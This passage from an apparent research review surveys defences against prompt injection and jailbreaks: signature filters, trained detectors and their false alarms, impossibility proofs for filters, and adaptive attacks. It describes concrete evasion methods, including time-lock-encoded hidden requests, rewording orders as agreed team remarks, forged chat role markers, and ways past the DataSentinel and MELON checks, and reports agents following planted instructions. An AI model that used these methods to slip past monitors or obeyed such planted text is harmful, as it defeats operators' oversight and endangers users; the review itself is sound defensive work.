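Another of his techniques checks a document for a change of author. It divides the text into overlapping windows of 50 tokens, measures features such as sentence length and the share of capital letters in each, and raises an alarm if neighbouring windows differ sharply. On his own test set, it increased the number of attacks caught from 24 to all 30. However, he had built that set knowing what the technique measured, and the planted text was often in capitals.

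He then made 50 new business documents from templates and planted reworded instructions in 30 of them, this time in the same tone as the surrounding text. The style check caught none of the 30 on its own, but caught 22 when combined with the patterns and sequence alignment. It also ignores anything shorter than 100 tokens, so it would skip many product reviews and payment descriptions.

Munirathinam's third technique lowers the filter's threshold for a sender who keeps sending messages that score just under it. In one test, ten messages scoring 0.65 got through against a threshold of 0.7, and the filter then blocked one scoring 0.63 from the same sender. This could slow down an attacker searching for the right wording, but it depends on recognising the sender, and an attacker may be able to open another account. A fourth technique gives the model a fake tool with no legitimate use and treats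 any attempt to call it as a sign of attack. He has checked that the code works but hasn't measured how many attacks it would catch.

All these figures come from one developer testing his own tool, and several of the test sets are small. But he also reports that when he rewrote 20 attacks using synonyms missing from the alignment filter's lists, the number it caught fell from 19 to none. The lists are public, so anyone can do the same.

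### Three reasons for a miss

A filter may miss an attack because the attacker has reworded it. For example, the operator may have a signature for a review that tells the chatbot to recommend another website, but a new review gives the same instruction in different words. Normalisation and similarity matching can help in this case, and the operator can add each new example to the filter.

A filter may also miss an attack because the method is new. Before researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot could leak data through the address of an image, an operator would have had little reason to store a pattern for it. Adding synonyms for older attacks to the filter wouldn't have helped. Until somebody discovers a new method and works out what its variants have in common, nobody can write a useful rule for it and every operator is exposed.

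In other cases, as in the Instagram takeovers, the harmful request contains nothing unusual. A patient, a new doctor and an abusive former partner could all type the same sentence asking for the patient's test results to be sent to a particular address.

All three people send the same sentence, so a filter that reads only that sentence has to treat them alike. If it blocks 80% of the impostors who send it, it will also block 80% of the patients who do. Better pattern matching can't separate them, so the operator has to use records outside the message to establish who is asking and what that person is entitled to see or change.

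The same applies when the request reaches the model through a document. An email asking an assistant to forward a contract may be reasonable if it comes from the owner's business partner and theft if it comes from a stranger. David C repeats a suggestion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The assistant could still summarise the stranger's email, but it couldn't forward the contract on the stranger's behalf, regardless of how the email was worded.

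AgentHarm, the last set in the table, gives some idea of how badly a filter can do when it judges such requests by their words. Munirathinam's patterns flagged a larger share of its harmless agent tasks (31.8%) than of its harmful ones (25%). The patterns were designed to find prompt injection, so this isn't a fair test of their main job, but an operator may well hope that one filter will catch both prompt injection and harmful requests.

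### The reports about Rufus

The evidence that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had a weak keyword filter rests on Reddit users' claims, so this often-cited example is thinly supported. Fast Company reports that, according to these users, Amazon used a simple keyword filter to stop people from using Rufus as a general chatbot. The users also said they could argue their way past the restrictions, or just tell Rufus to stop refusing, and then use the underlying model without limits or payment.

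Other parts have better support. Amazon says Rufus uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova models and a custom model, so the users were at least partly right about the underlying models. Tenable, which sells security products, published screenshots from September 2024 in which Rufus revealed its system prompt. Fast Company describes a demonstration by researchers in which Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Either a keyword filter or a model that had learned its rules imperfectly could make both mistakes.

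Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes a post of 6 March 2026 in which Rufus answered a technical question about robotics. When the site ran its own tests, Rufus explained the difference between two kinds of computer processor, which a shop assistant might reasonably do, and began to answer a question about the AI market before stopping abruptly. The site's other attempts failed. These results are much weaker than the headline suggests, and a few attempts can't establish how often the restrictions fail.

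Only Amazon could say which component let each request through. Amazon is replacing Rufus with its Alexa assistant, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*, so outsiders may not get another chance to test Rufus.

### Could a perfect filter exist?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules from semantic ones. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on certain words, concerns the characters in a text, and software can check it exactly. A semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for fraud, concerns what the text means or does. Operators mostly want semantic rules, which are much harder to enforce.

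Glukhov and colleagues' first argument concerns computer code. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a forbidden way. A filter that had to judge any code a chatbot might read or write would face the same problem. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Antivirus software is also useful despite the theorem.

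Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. If the filter permits one output, such as a soup recipe, and forbids another, such as a plan for tax fraud, there is a code that swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. A user who has given the model this code can then receive the recipe and turn it back into the fraud plan.

The filter receives only the recipe and can't determine whether the user has the code. If it must block anything the user might be able to decode into forbidden text, it has to block the recipe too. The same argument applies to every other permitted output, so the filter must block either everything (P is empty) or nothing (P equals S).

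This proof assumes a model that can apply any code a user describes, sets a very strict standard for the filter, and covers only outputs. A user would also need to know the fraud plan already to write that particular code, so a real attacker would use a general cipher. The reply would then usually look like gibberish, and there is little reason for a shop's chatbot to send that to customers.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a more practical attack, which they call a mosaic prompt. The user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Ransomware, for example, needs a function that finds files and another that encrypts them, and both have legitimate uses. Even a filter that judged every reply correctly would allow both. The attacker must know how to fit the pieces together, so the method is less useful to beginners.

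*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how a coded request could look completely ordinary. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The attacker has a small model write an innocent-looking question, but replaces the random numbers with an encrypted request, which also looks random. A specially built chatbot can work backwards from the words to the numbers, decrypt the request and carry it out.

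To keep the filter from doing the same, the attacker locks the request with a time-lock puzzle. Its solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring the number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The attacker makes n by multiplying two secret prime numbers, p and q. Knowing them allows a shortcut: the attacker calculates e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then needs only rᵉ mod n, which takes far fewer steps. As far as cryptographers know, anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The attacker chooses t so that the chatbot has time to finish and the filter doesn't.

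Ball and colleagues prove that, if such puzzles are secure, no filter that runs much faster than this chatbot can distinguish the coded questions from innocent ones. The speed difference is realistic, since operators want a filter that costs less than the model it protects. The chatbot is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues built it to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that a supposedly theoretical flaw in the Ethereum cryptocurrency network led to the theft of more than $60 million in 2016. The theft is a good reason to take such warnings seriously, but it doesn't show that commercial chatbots can decode these messages.

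They also prove a result for filters that check replies, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the chatbot. For that proof, they choose both the chatbot and the standard for which replies are harmful. None of their results rules out a defence that inspects the model's internal workings.

These proofs give reason to doubt any claim that an outside filter will stop every attack on every model. They don't give a success rate, and they would hold whether a clinic's filter stopped 99% of this year's attacks or 1%. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Those measures also suit the requests that look innocent until someone checks who sent them.

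### What signatures are good for

Many attackers copy a method that has already worked for someone else, and most don't use time-lock puzzles. Signatures deal with copied attacks efficiently because comparing text with stored patterns takes little computing power. An operator can therefore check every review and email before paying a vendor to process any of them. Munirathinam's comparison on the six test sets, including the runs with his added techniques, took about four minutes.

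Signatures are also easy to understand. When one blocks a customer's message, the operator can see which words it matched and change it without retraining anything. If an attack starts to spread, the operator can block its exact wording the same day and look for a more general fix later.

The main risk is that a hurried rule will also block honest customers. CRS sensibly suggests running stricter rules and recording their matches before letting the rules block anyone. A shop could test a new rule this way on a week of real refund requests and correct it before it blocked any customers.

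## Do trained detectors recognise attacks they have not seen?

People can write a signature only for an attack they already know about. A trained detector learns from examples, so it can sometimes recognise an attack that nobody has described before. It does this less reliably than published scores suggest, because the usual tests contain attacks that closely resemble the training examples.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

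Developers begin with a large collection of texts and label each one as an attack or as harmless. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, used 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, mostly from 20 public datasets. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, h. In the simplest design, the detector multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

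s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w until attacks tend to score near 1 and harmless texts near 0. For each text, the training program calculates a penalty,

L = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)],

where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. A harmless text that scores 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 0.11, but one that scores 0.9 incurs 2.30, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

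The operator then chooses a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as an attack. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this trade-off for Li and Liu's detector, now called PIGuard, on records that an office or banking assistant might fetch. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector caught nearly three-quarters of the records with planted instructions but flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of the harmless records, it caught only 2.1% of the attacks.

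### Small classifiers and language-model judges

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier built only to detect attacks. Operators can run either of its two sizes on their own computers without paying a vendor for each message. They can also use a general language model as a judge. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one fetched record, and asked whether the record contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the model's first word.

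A judge can take the user's request into account, but it is much slower. In Li and Liu's tests, small classifiers took about 15 milliseconds per text and GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds. At those speeds, checking 100,000 messages one after another would take about 25 minutes with a classifier and nine days with GPT-4o. Newer models and parallel processing would change these times, but the operator would still have to pay for the judge. If the judge and the chatbot have the same price per word, screening every message roughly doubles the cost of processing incoming text.

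A judge's results also depend on how the operator words the question. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings with one model, which caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. It caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but with that wording it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A fifth wording asked the model to reason first, but on attack texts its answers were always cut off before they reached a usable verdict.

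### Why ordinary tests flatter a detector

Developers often shuffle all their examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. If hundreds of the attacks come from the same few templates, this puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The detector can then score well by recognising the templates.

Li and Liu reported that the detector PIGuard caught 77.4% of attacks, almost as many as GPT-4o, which caught 79.1%. Some of those attacks came from BIPIA, a collection of instructions planted in emails, tables and programming advice. Liu later found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's published training data. None of the attacks in BIPIA's official test half were among them, and PIGuard caught 95.1% of those at a 1% false positive rate. But the same people had created both halves in the same way, so this result is weak evidence of how well PIGuard catches attacks from other sources.

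*Gate AI* (2026) describes a test that groups texts when the fragments they share make up about 80% or more of all the fragments in either text. It then puts each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This keeps close copies of training texts out of the test set, but the detector can still learn other patterns specific to a dataset.

Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A detector trained on them may learn that anything laid out like an office email is harmless, because every email in its training data was. It would then be likely to miss an attack laid out the same way. Fomin found that a classifier could identify which dataset a text came from 96.6% of the time, so detectors have plenty of clues like email layout to learn from.

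### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, tested detectors on datasets not used to train them. He collected about 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks, planted instructions, attempts to extract passwords and harmless messages. His detectors took as input a list of numbers representing the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. He trained a detector on 16 of the 17 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset.

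He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits but fell to 0.912 when he held out whole datasets. The detector therefore misranked about 88 of every 1,000 pairs of attack and harmless text, up from 4. The drop was similar or larger with three other language models.

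Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy, the share of texts that the detector classified correctly.

| Dataset | Trained on other texts from the same dataset | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless text) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (attacks and harmless text) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
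| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless text) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset (attacks and harmless text) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron result should still worry a company that wants to screen its email. All the Enron messages were harmless, but the detector flagged 17.4% of them when its training data included none.

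Fomin also held out whole categories of attack from training. For openly harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with the whole category held out. For indirect injections, it hardly changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on other indirect injection datasets had apparently done little to help the detector recognise a new one.

To look for the cause, Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a version of the detector that used more interpretable features. For each feature, he calculated

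r = min (w₋ᵢ / w),

where w is its weight after training on everything and w₋ᵢ is its weight after training without dataset i. The minimum is taken over all the datasets. For 14 of the 50, r was below 0.5, which means that removing a single dataset at least halved the feature's weight or reversed its effect. Deleting those 14 features barely changed the results, however, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. He also tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

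### Detectors inside an agent

Distribution shift is the difference between a detector's training data and the data it processes in use. It is especially large when a detector trained on chat messages has to check database records. Liu tested 15 detectors and two judges on such records from AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

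Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, which produced records known to be harmless. He then planted instructions and ran the calls again. In τ-bench he put them in product names, which a seller on an online marketplace might control. The table shows how many attacks some of the systems caught when Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts, except for the first column, which shows false alarms at the usual threshold.

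| System | Harmless AgentDojo records flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

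An operator who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. The 15 detectors' rankings on the two tests were essentially unrelated. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless records in one simulated environment usually did so in the other.

PIGuard was no better at detecting attacks whose wording had appeared in its training data than at detecting new ones. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the records containing those attacks and 55.8% of the records containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs had the best results in both environments. Liu found none of the test attacks in the training sources he checked for it, but its developers had trained it on the same format, with instructions planted in documents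 and tool results.

Detectors can therefore recognise new attacks, but mainly in the kinds of text they were trained on. Even then, some attack goals are hard to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA instructions that make an assistant do an unrelated but harmless task, but no other system caught more than 39%. All the environments were simulated and Liu chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks, so an operator should expect different percentages on its own records.

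### Harmless messages with suspicious words

A detector can also learn to react to single words. Li and Liu give the example of a programmer who asks, "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" The detector ProtectAI v2 classified this as an attack, apparently because attackers often tell models to ignore their instructions.

To measure the problem, Li and Liu looked for words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words and checked them by hand. The 339 messages form NotInject, the test set on which Munirathinam's sequence alignment raised false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43% of the messages, and the first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99%.

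Li and Liu then tried to correct this fault in their own detector. They tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. No single token can be an attack, so every flag was a false alarm. They generated 1,000 harmless messages containing the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. Although retraining corrected the detector's reaction to suspicious words, the detector later flagged 29.5% of Liu's harmless AgentDojo records, including a message confirming that a password had been updated.

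*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors, including the newer Prompt Guard 2, on the 113 NotInject messages with three suspicious words. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 53.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 11.5%. Removing the suspicious words cut these rates to 23.8% and 1.7%, so the words caused most of the false alarms.

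The commercial detector Lakera Guard flagged 58.5% of the same messages with the words and still flagged 47.7% without them. In 2024, Li and Liu found that it flagged only about 12% of the full NotInject set. That set includes easier messages, and the company may have changed its service since then, so an operator can't rely on either figure without a new test.

Some newer models are less sensitive to suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the messages with one or two suspicious words and 2.7% of those with three. Another model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of messages with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. But a detector can easily achieve a low false positive rate by flagging almost nothing. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged one of the 339 harmless messages but caught only 28.3% of the attacks.

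### Ten attacks in 100,000 messages

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It will correctly flag

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 attacks

and wrongly flag

99,990 × 0.01 = 999.9 harmless messages.

Only 9.9 of about 1,010 alerts are real, or roughly 1%. If p is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

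dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Catching every attack would hardly change this result, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless messages. For half the alerts to be real attacks, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. NotInject, with 339 messages, is too small to confirm such a low rate. As a rule of thumb, an operator would have to test about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%.

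A larger share of alerts are real when attacks are more common. With 1,000 attacks in 100,000 messages, the same detector would produce 990 real alerts and 990 false ones. An alert may therefore deserve much more attention during an active attack than on an ordinary day.

For a patient helpline, the false alarms in the first example could mean turning away about 1,000 harmless messages to stop ten attacks. Some patients would be turned away more often than others. Someone who asks whether to ignore a warning on a medicine packet may trigger the detector every time, and may need an answer urgently. The helpline would do better to pass flagged messages to a nurse than to refuse them, if it has enough nurses.

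A bank might ask its staff to check the alerts. If each check took three minutes, they would spend about 50 hours finding ten attacks, and they might start dismissing alerts without looking closely. The bank could let a flagged customer keep asking general questions but hold any payment until someone had checked it. This would disrupt the customer less than blocking the conversation, although a delayed payment can still cause trouble.

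An agent also creates more opportunities for false alarms because it may fetch several records for one task. If each of k records has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

Liu's AgentDojo tasks used about 3.5 records on average. With ProtectAI v2's false positive rate of 30.1%, the formula predicts that 71% of harmless tasks would trigger an alarm, and Liu found 69.1%. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a task that needed ten records would have nearly a 10% chance of being interrupted unnecessarily.

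### A small shop's chatbot

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a platform that lets small companies set up customer support chatbots without writing code. In *Securing LLM-as-a-Service for Small Businesses*, they tested defences for a real shop, All Table Sports Australia, using 250 genuine customer queries and 250 attacks adapted to online retail.

A trained detector called GenTel-Shield caught 204 of 250 attacks and wrongly flagged one customer query. The researchers also tested detailed rules in the system prompt that told the chatbot to classify each message and refuse attacks. With these rules alone, the three chatbot models caught 249 or 250 attacks and flagged no customer queries. With both defences, they caught all 250 attacks, with one false alarm. Without either defence, the models refused between one and three attacks. The rules increased response times on the researchers' platform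 by 3% to 7%.

The genuine customer queries make this a better test of false alarms than invented ones would, but there were only 250 of them. With one false alarm in 250, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.2%, or between 10 and 2,200 false alarms per 100,000 harmless messages. The rules raised no false alarms, but their true rate could still be about 1%.

The test was easier than it looks because the attacks came from datasets that GenTel-Shield's own developers had published, and Xie and colleagues had refined their rules by repeatedly testing them against known attack patterns. They warn that the rules may not work in other settings or against new kinds of attack. Their results support using both defences together but don't show that either would catch an attack from an unfamiliar source.

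### Inspecting a message in steps

In *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, Shavit (2026) used language models to inspect each text by a fixed procedure instead of training a new classifier. Shavit works for the security vendor Silverfort. A main model first writes code to tidy the text and decode any parts that appear to be encoded. The code divides the result into overlapping sections, and separate model calls check each section for signs of an attack. The main model then combines the findings and gives a verdict for the whole text.

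The procedure is meant to catch disguised and split instructions that get past keyword filters. The overlapping sections also ensure the models check every part of a long document.

Shavit tested the procedure with three models, using 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts for each. The attacks imitated those of AutoDAN, a program that produces jailbreaks by repeatedly changing and selecting prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 92.5% of attacks with no false alarms, GPT-4o caught 97% with one, and GPT-5.2 caught 98% with four. The procedure also caught every attack from a public collection of newer injections, but Shavit does not say how many there were.

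When GPT-5.2 checked each text directly, without the procedure, it reportedly caught only 59.6% of the attacks, which suggests that the procedure helps a lot. However, the figures reported for the direct check can't all be right. They include 100% precision, which means that every alert was a real attack, but also a false positive rate of 1.67%, which means that some alerts were false.

All 400 attacks used the same style, so the main test doesn't measure how well the procedure handles unfamiliar attacks. A language model also wrote the harmless prompts, which may be easier to classify than real customers' messages. At a false positive rate of 2%, GPT-5.2 would wrongly flag about 2,000 of every 100,000 harmless messages.

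The procedure also took up to three times as long as a direct check. Shavit suggests that operators run a faster detector first and use the full procedure only on texts it flags as suspicious. This would save time and might remove many of the first detector's false alarms, but any attack it missed would never reach the full procedure. Shavit did not test the procedure against attackers who revise their messages until one gets through.

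## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence?

Like most of the tests described so far, Shavit's used static attacks, written in advance without regard to the defence. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence. Several defences that stop nearly all static attacks fail most of the time against adaptive ones.

### The order of moves

An operator has to choose a defence and switch it on before attackers can probe it. The operator can update it later, but each version stays the same while attackers work on it.

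Let S(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. The attacker will look for the attack with the highest rate, so the operator should choose the defence that makes this highest rate as low as possible:

min_D max_a S(a, D).

Here D can be any defence that leaves the chatbot useful. Without that condition, the best defence would be to refuse every message. The attack a can be anything the attacker can find with the available time, money and access.

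A static benchmark calculates something else. It takes a fixed list of m attacks and averages their success rates:

[S(a₁, D) + S(a₂, D) + … + S(aₘ, D)] / m.

The benchmark's average success rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack on the list or use one that isn't on it. The true figure may be far higher.

A benchmark that contains only old attacks can lead an operator to choose the wrong defence. Suppose an old attack succeeds 1% of the time against defence A and 10% of the time against defence B, while a new attack succeeds 90% of the time against A and 30% against B. A would score better on the benchmark, but an operator facing an attacker who can find the new attack should choose B.

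### New attacks for a new model

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an early measurement of how much more often attacks succeed when attackers adapt them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack made the agent carry out a planted instruction in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases.

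The testers developed the attacks on one group of office tasks and measured them on another, so they had not just fitted the wording to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments. Developers have since replaced this model with much stronger ones, so the 81% doesn't describe current agents. But the model had resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor, and an operator who looked only at those results would have greatly overestimated its security.

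### Four ways to search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences using four methods. Each method repeats the same loop. It proposes some texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch.

Gradient search uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which token changes would make the attacker's desired reply more likely, so it needs full access to the model. It is unreliable because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence.

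In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks and receives a score for each. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it writes more attacks like the high-scoring ones. For each test case, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts each.

The third method also uses a language model to write attacks but doesn't change the model's weights. A program stores earlier attempts and selects some for the model to improve, while another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The program keeps attempts of different lengths and styles so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries to the defended system per case.

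The last method was a competition that offered $20,000 in prizes and attracted more than 500 people. Participants wrote text for the agent to encounter, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and then revised their text.

### Twelve defences

Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved material, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Four are detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The remaining two, DataSentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

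Most developers of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. Model-guided search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from the reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, compared with 96% for gradient search. It also succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

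The table gives results for two of the models that Nasr and colleagues protected with seven of the defences. The static columns show how often one standard AgentDojo attack worked. The search columns show the share of cases in which model-guided search found at least one attack text that worked. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini tasks completed |
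|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

A static score can mean little. GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack every time without any added defence, so a benchmark based on that attack would have given every product in the table a perfect score. Yet the search succeeded against the unprotected model in 75% of cases.

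Spotlighting and PIGuard did make GPT-5 Mini harder to attack, reducing the search's success to just under half. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome these defences too, but they didn't test that.

PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but with it the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence. This fits Liu's finding that PIGuard often flags harmless AgentDojo records.

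Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office notes and didn't tell the model to disregard anything, so a stricter detector would also flag many real notes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem, because their attacks also got past combinations of them. The researchers still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, since these are easy to install and stop some careless or unskilled attackers.

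### A secret key that stayed secret

DataSentinel's developers had already tried to prepare it for attackers who adapt. Before the main model processes a document, a separate detector model receives the document with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. The software treats the document as safe only if the detector repeats the key, because a failure to do so suggests that something in the document diverted the detector. The developers trained the detector against simulated attackers and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

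To beat this defence, an attacker must write text that changes what the main model does without disrupting the detector model's task. Nasr and colleagues tested the defence with two harmless tasks. The user asked the main model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker tried to make it judge whether the text was spam instead. The researchers also ran the test with the tasks reversed.

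An attacking model was trained with reinforcement learning, using a score that rewarded both repeating the key and switching the task. Its early attempts were crude and failed immediately. After some training, a few texts partly worked, and the model quickly refined them into one that worked reliably.

The successful text redefined the model's task rather than ordering the model to abandon it. It presented the attacker's goal as the main purpose and the user's original question as evidence to consider along the way. Nothing in the text conflicted with the detector model's instruction to repeat the key, so the detector still repeated it and DataSentinel missed the attack in every case. The main model then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without a defence.

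MELON's hidden check failed in a similar way. It runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the second run makes the same tool calls, the instruction for them must have come from the document. Without any information about MELON, the search beat this check in 76% of cases on one model. When Nasr and colleagues described MELON to the attacking model, it soon wrote instructions that applied only during the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

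### Why rewording works

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) looked for the causes of these failures. They tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and recorded the success rates of the strongest static attack and the strongest of six adaptive attacks against each defence. Averaged across the defences, these rates were 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

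The two averages aren't directly comparable. The researchers tested static attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so they tried those on only 40, chosen because the unprotected model was already vulnerable there. PIGuard's highest failure rates were 5.7% against static attacks (24 of 420 cases) and 50% against adaptive attacks (20 of 40). Those 20 cases could in principle all be among the 24, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

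The explanation for the failures holds whatever the exact size of the gap. According to He and colleagues, all seven defences check whether a piece of text resembles an injection or affects the model as one would. The attacker controls that text and can keep changing it until it passes, while preserving the goal. For example, an order to send a file can become a remark that the team has agreed to send it.

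In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) provide evidence that detectors react to superficial features of this kind. They planted an invented conversation in the material an agent retrieved. The user and assistant in this conversation gradually agreed that the attacker's action was necessary. One version was plain text, and another contained forged copies of the special markers that show each message's role.

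On AgentDojo, ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 5.2% of cases, averaged over six open models. The invented conversation succeeded in 20.0% of cases as plain text and 39.0% with forged markers. The markers made a bigger difference on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. There, ordinary instructions succeeded in 15.1% of cases, the plain-text conversation in 7.7%, and the conversation with forged markers in 52.3%.

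Two detectors, Protect AI's and Lakera Guard, made every version of the attack succeed less often. With either in place, though, the plain conversation succeeded more often than the one with forged markers. The two conversations differed only in the markers, so Chang and colleagues infer that the detectors mainly recognised the markers and often missed the persuasion. Both detectors also removed an agent's entire search result or document after a single alarm, which often left the agent unable to finish the user's task.

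Chang and colleagues anticipated a defence that removes anything resembling a marker. They changed 10% of the characters in the markers at random, which is enough to defeat a simple rule. The altered attacks still did better than ordinary planted instructions on all three models they tried.

He and colleagues found that training a model on attacks can also fail because the attacks lack variety. Developers usually train on a few handwritten kinds of attack. An attacking model can generate more, but if it is rewarded only for success, it tends to find one approach that works and repeat it with small variations. When He and colleagues added attacks generated this way to the training data, most followed two patterns. After training, the model followed instructions from one unfamiliar family of attacks in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%.

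### Checking the action against the task

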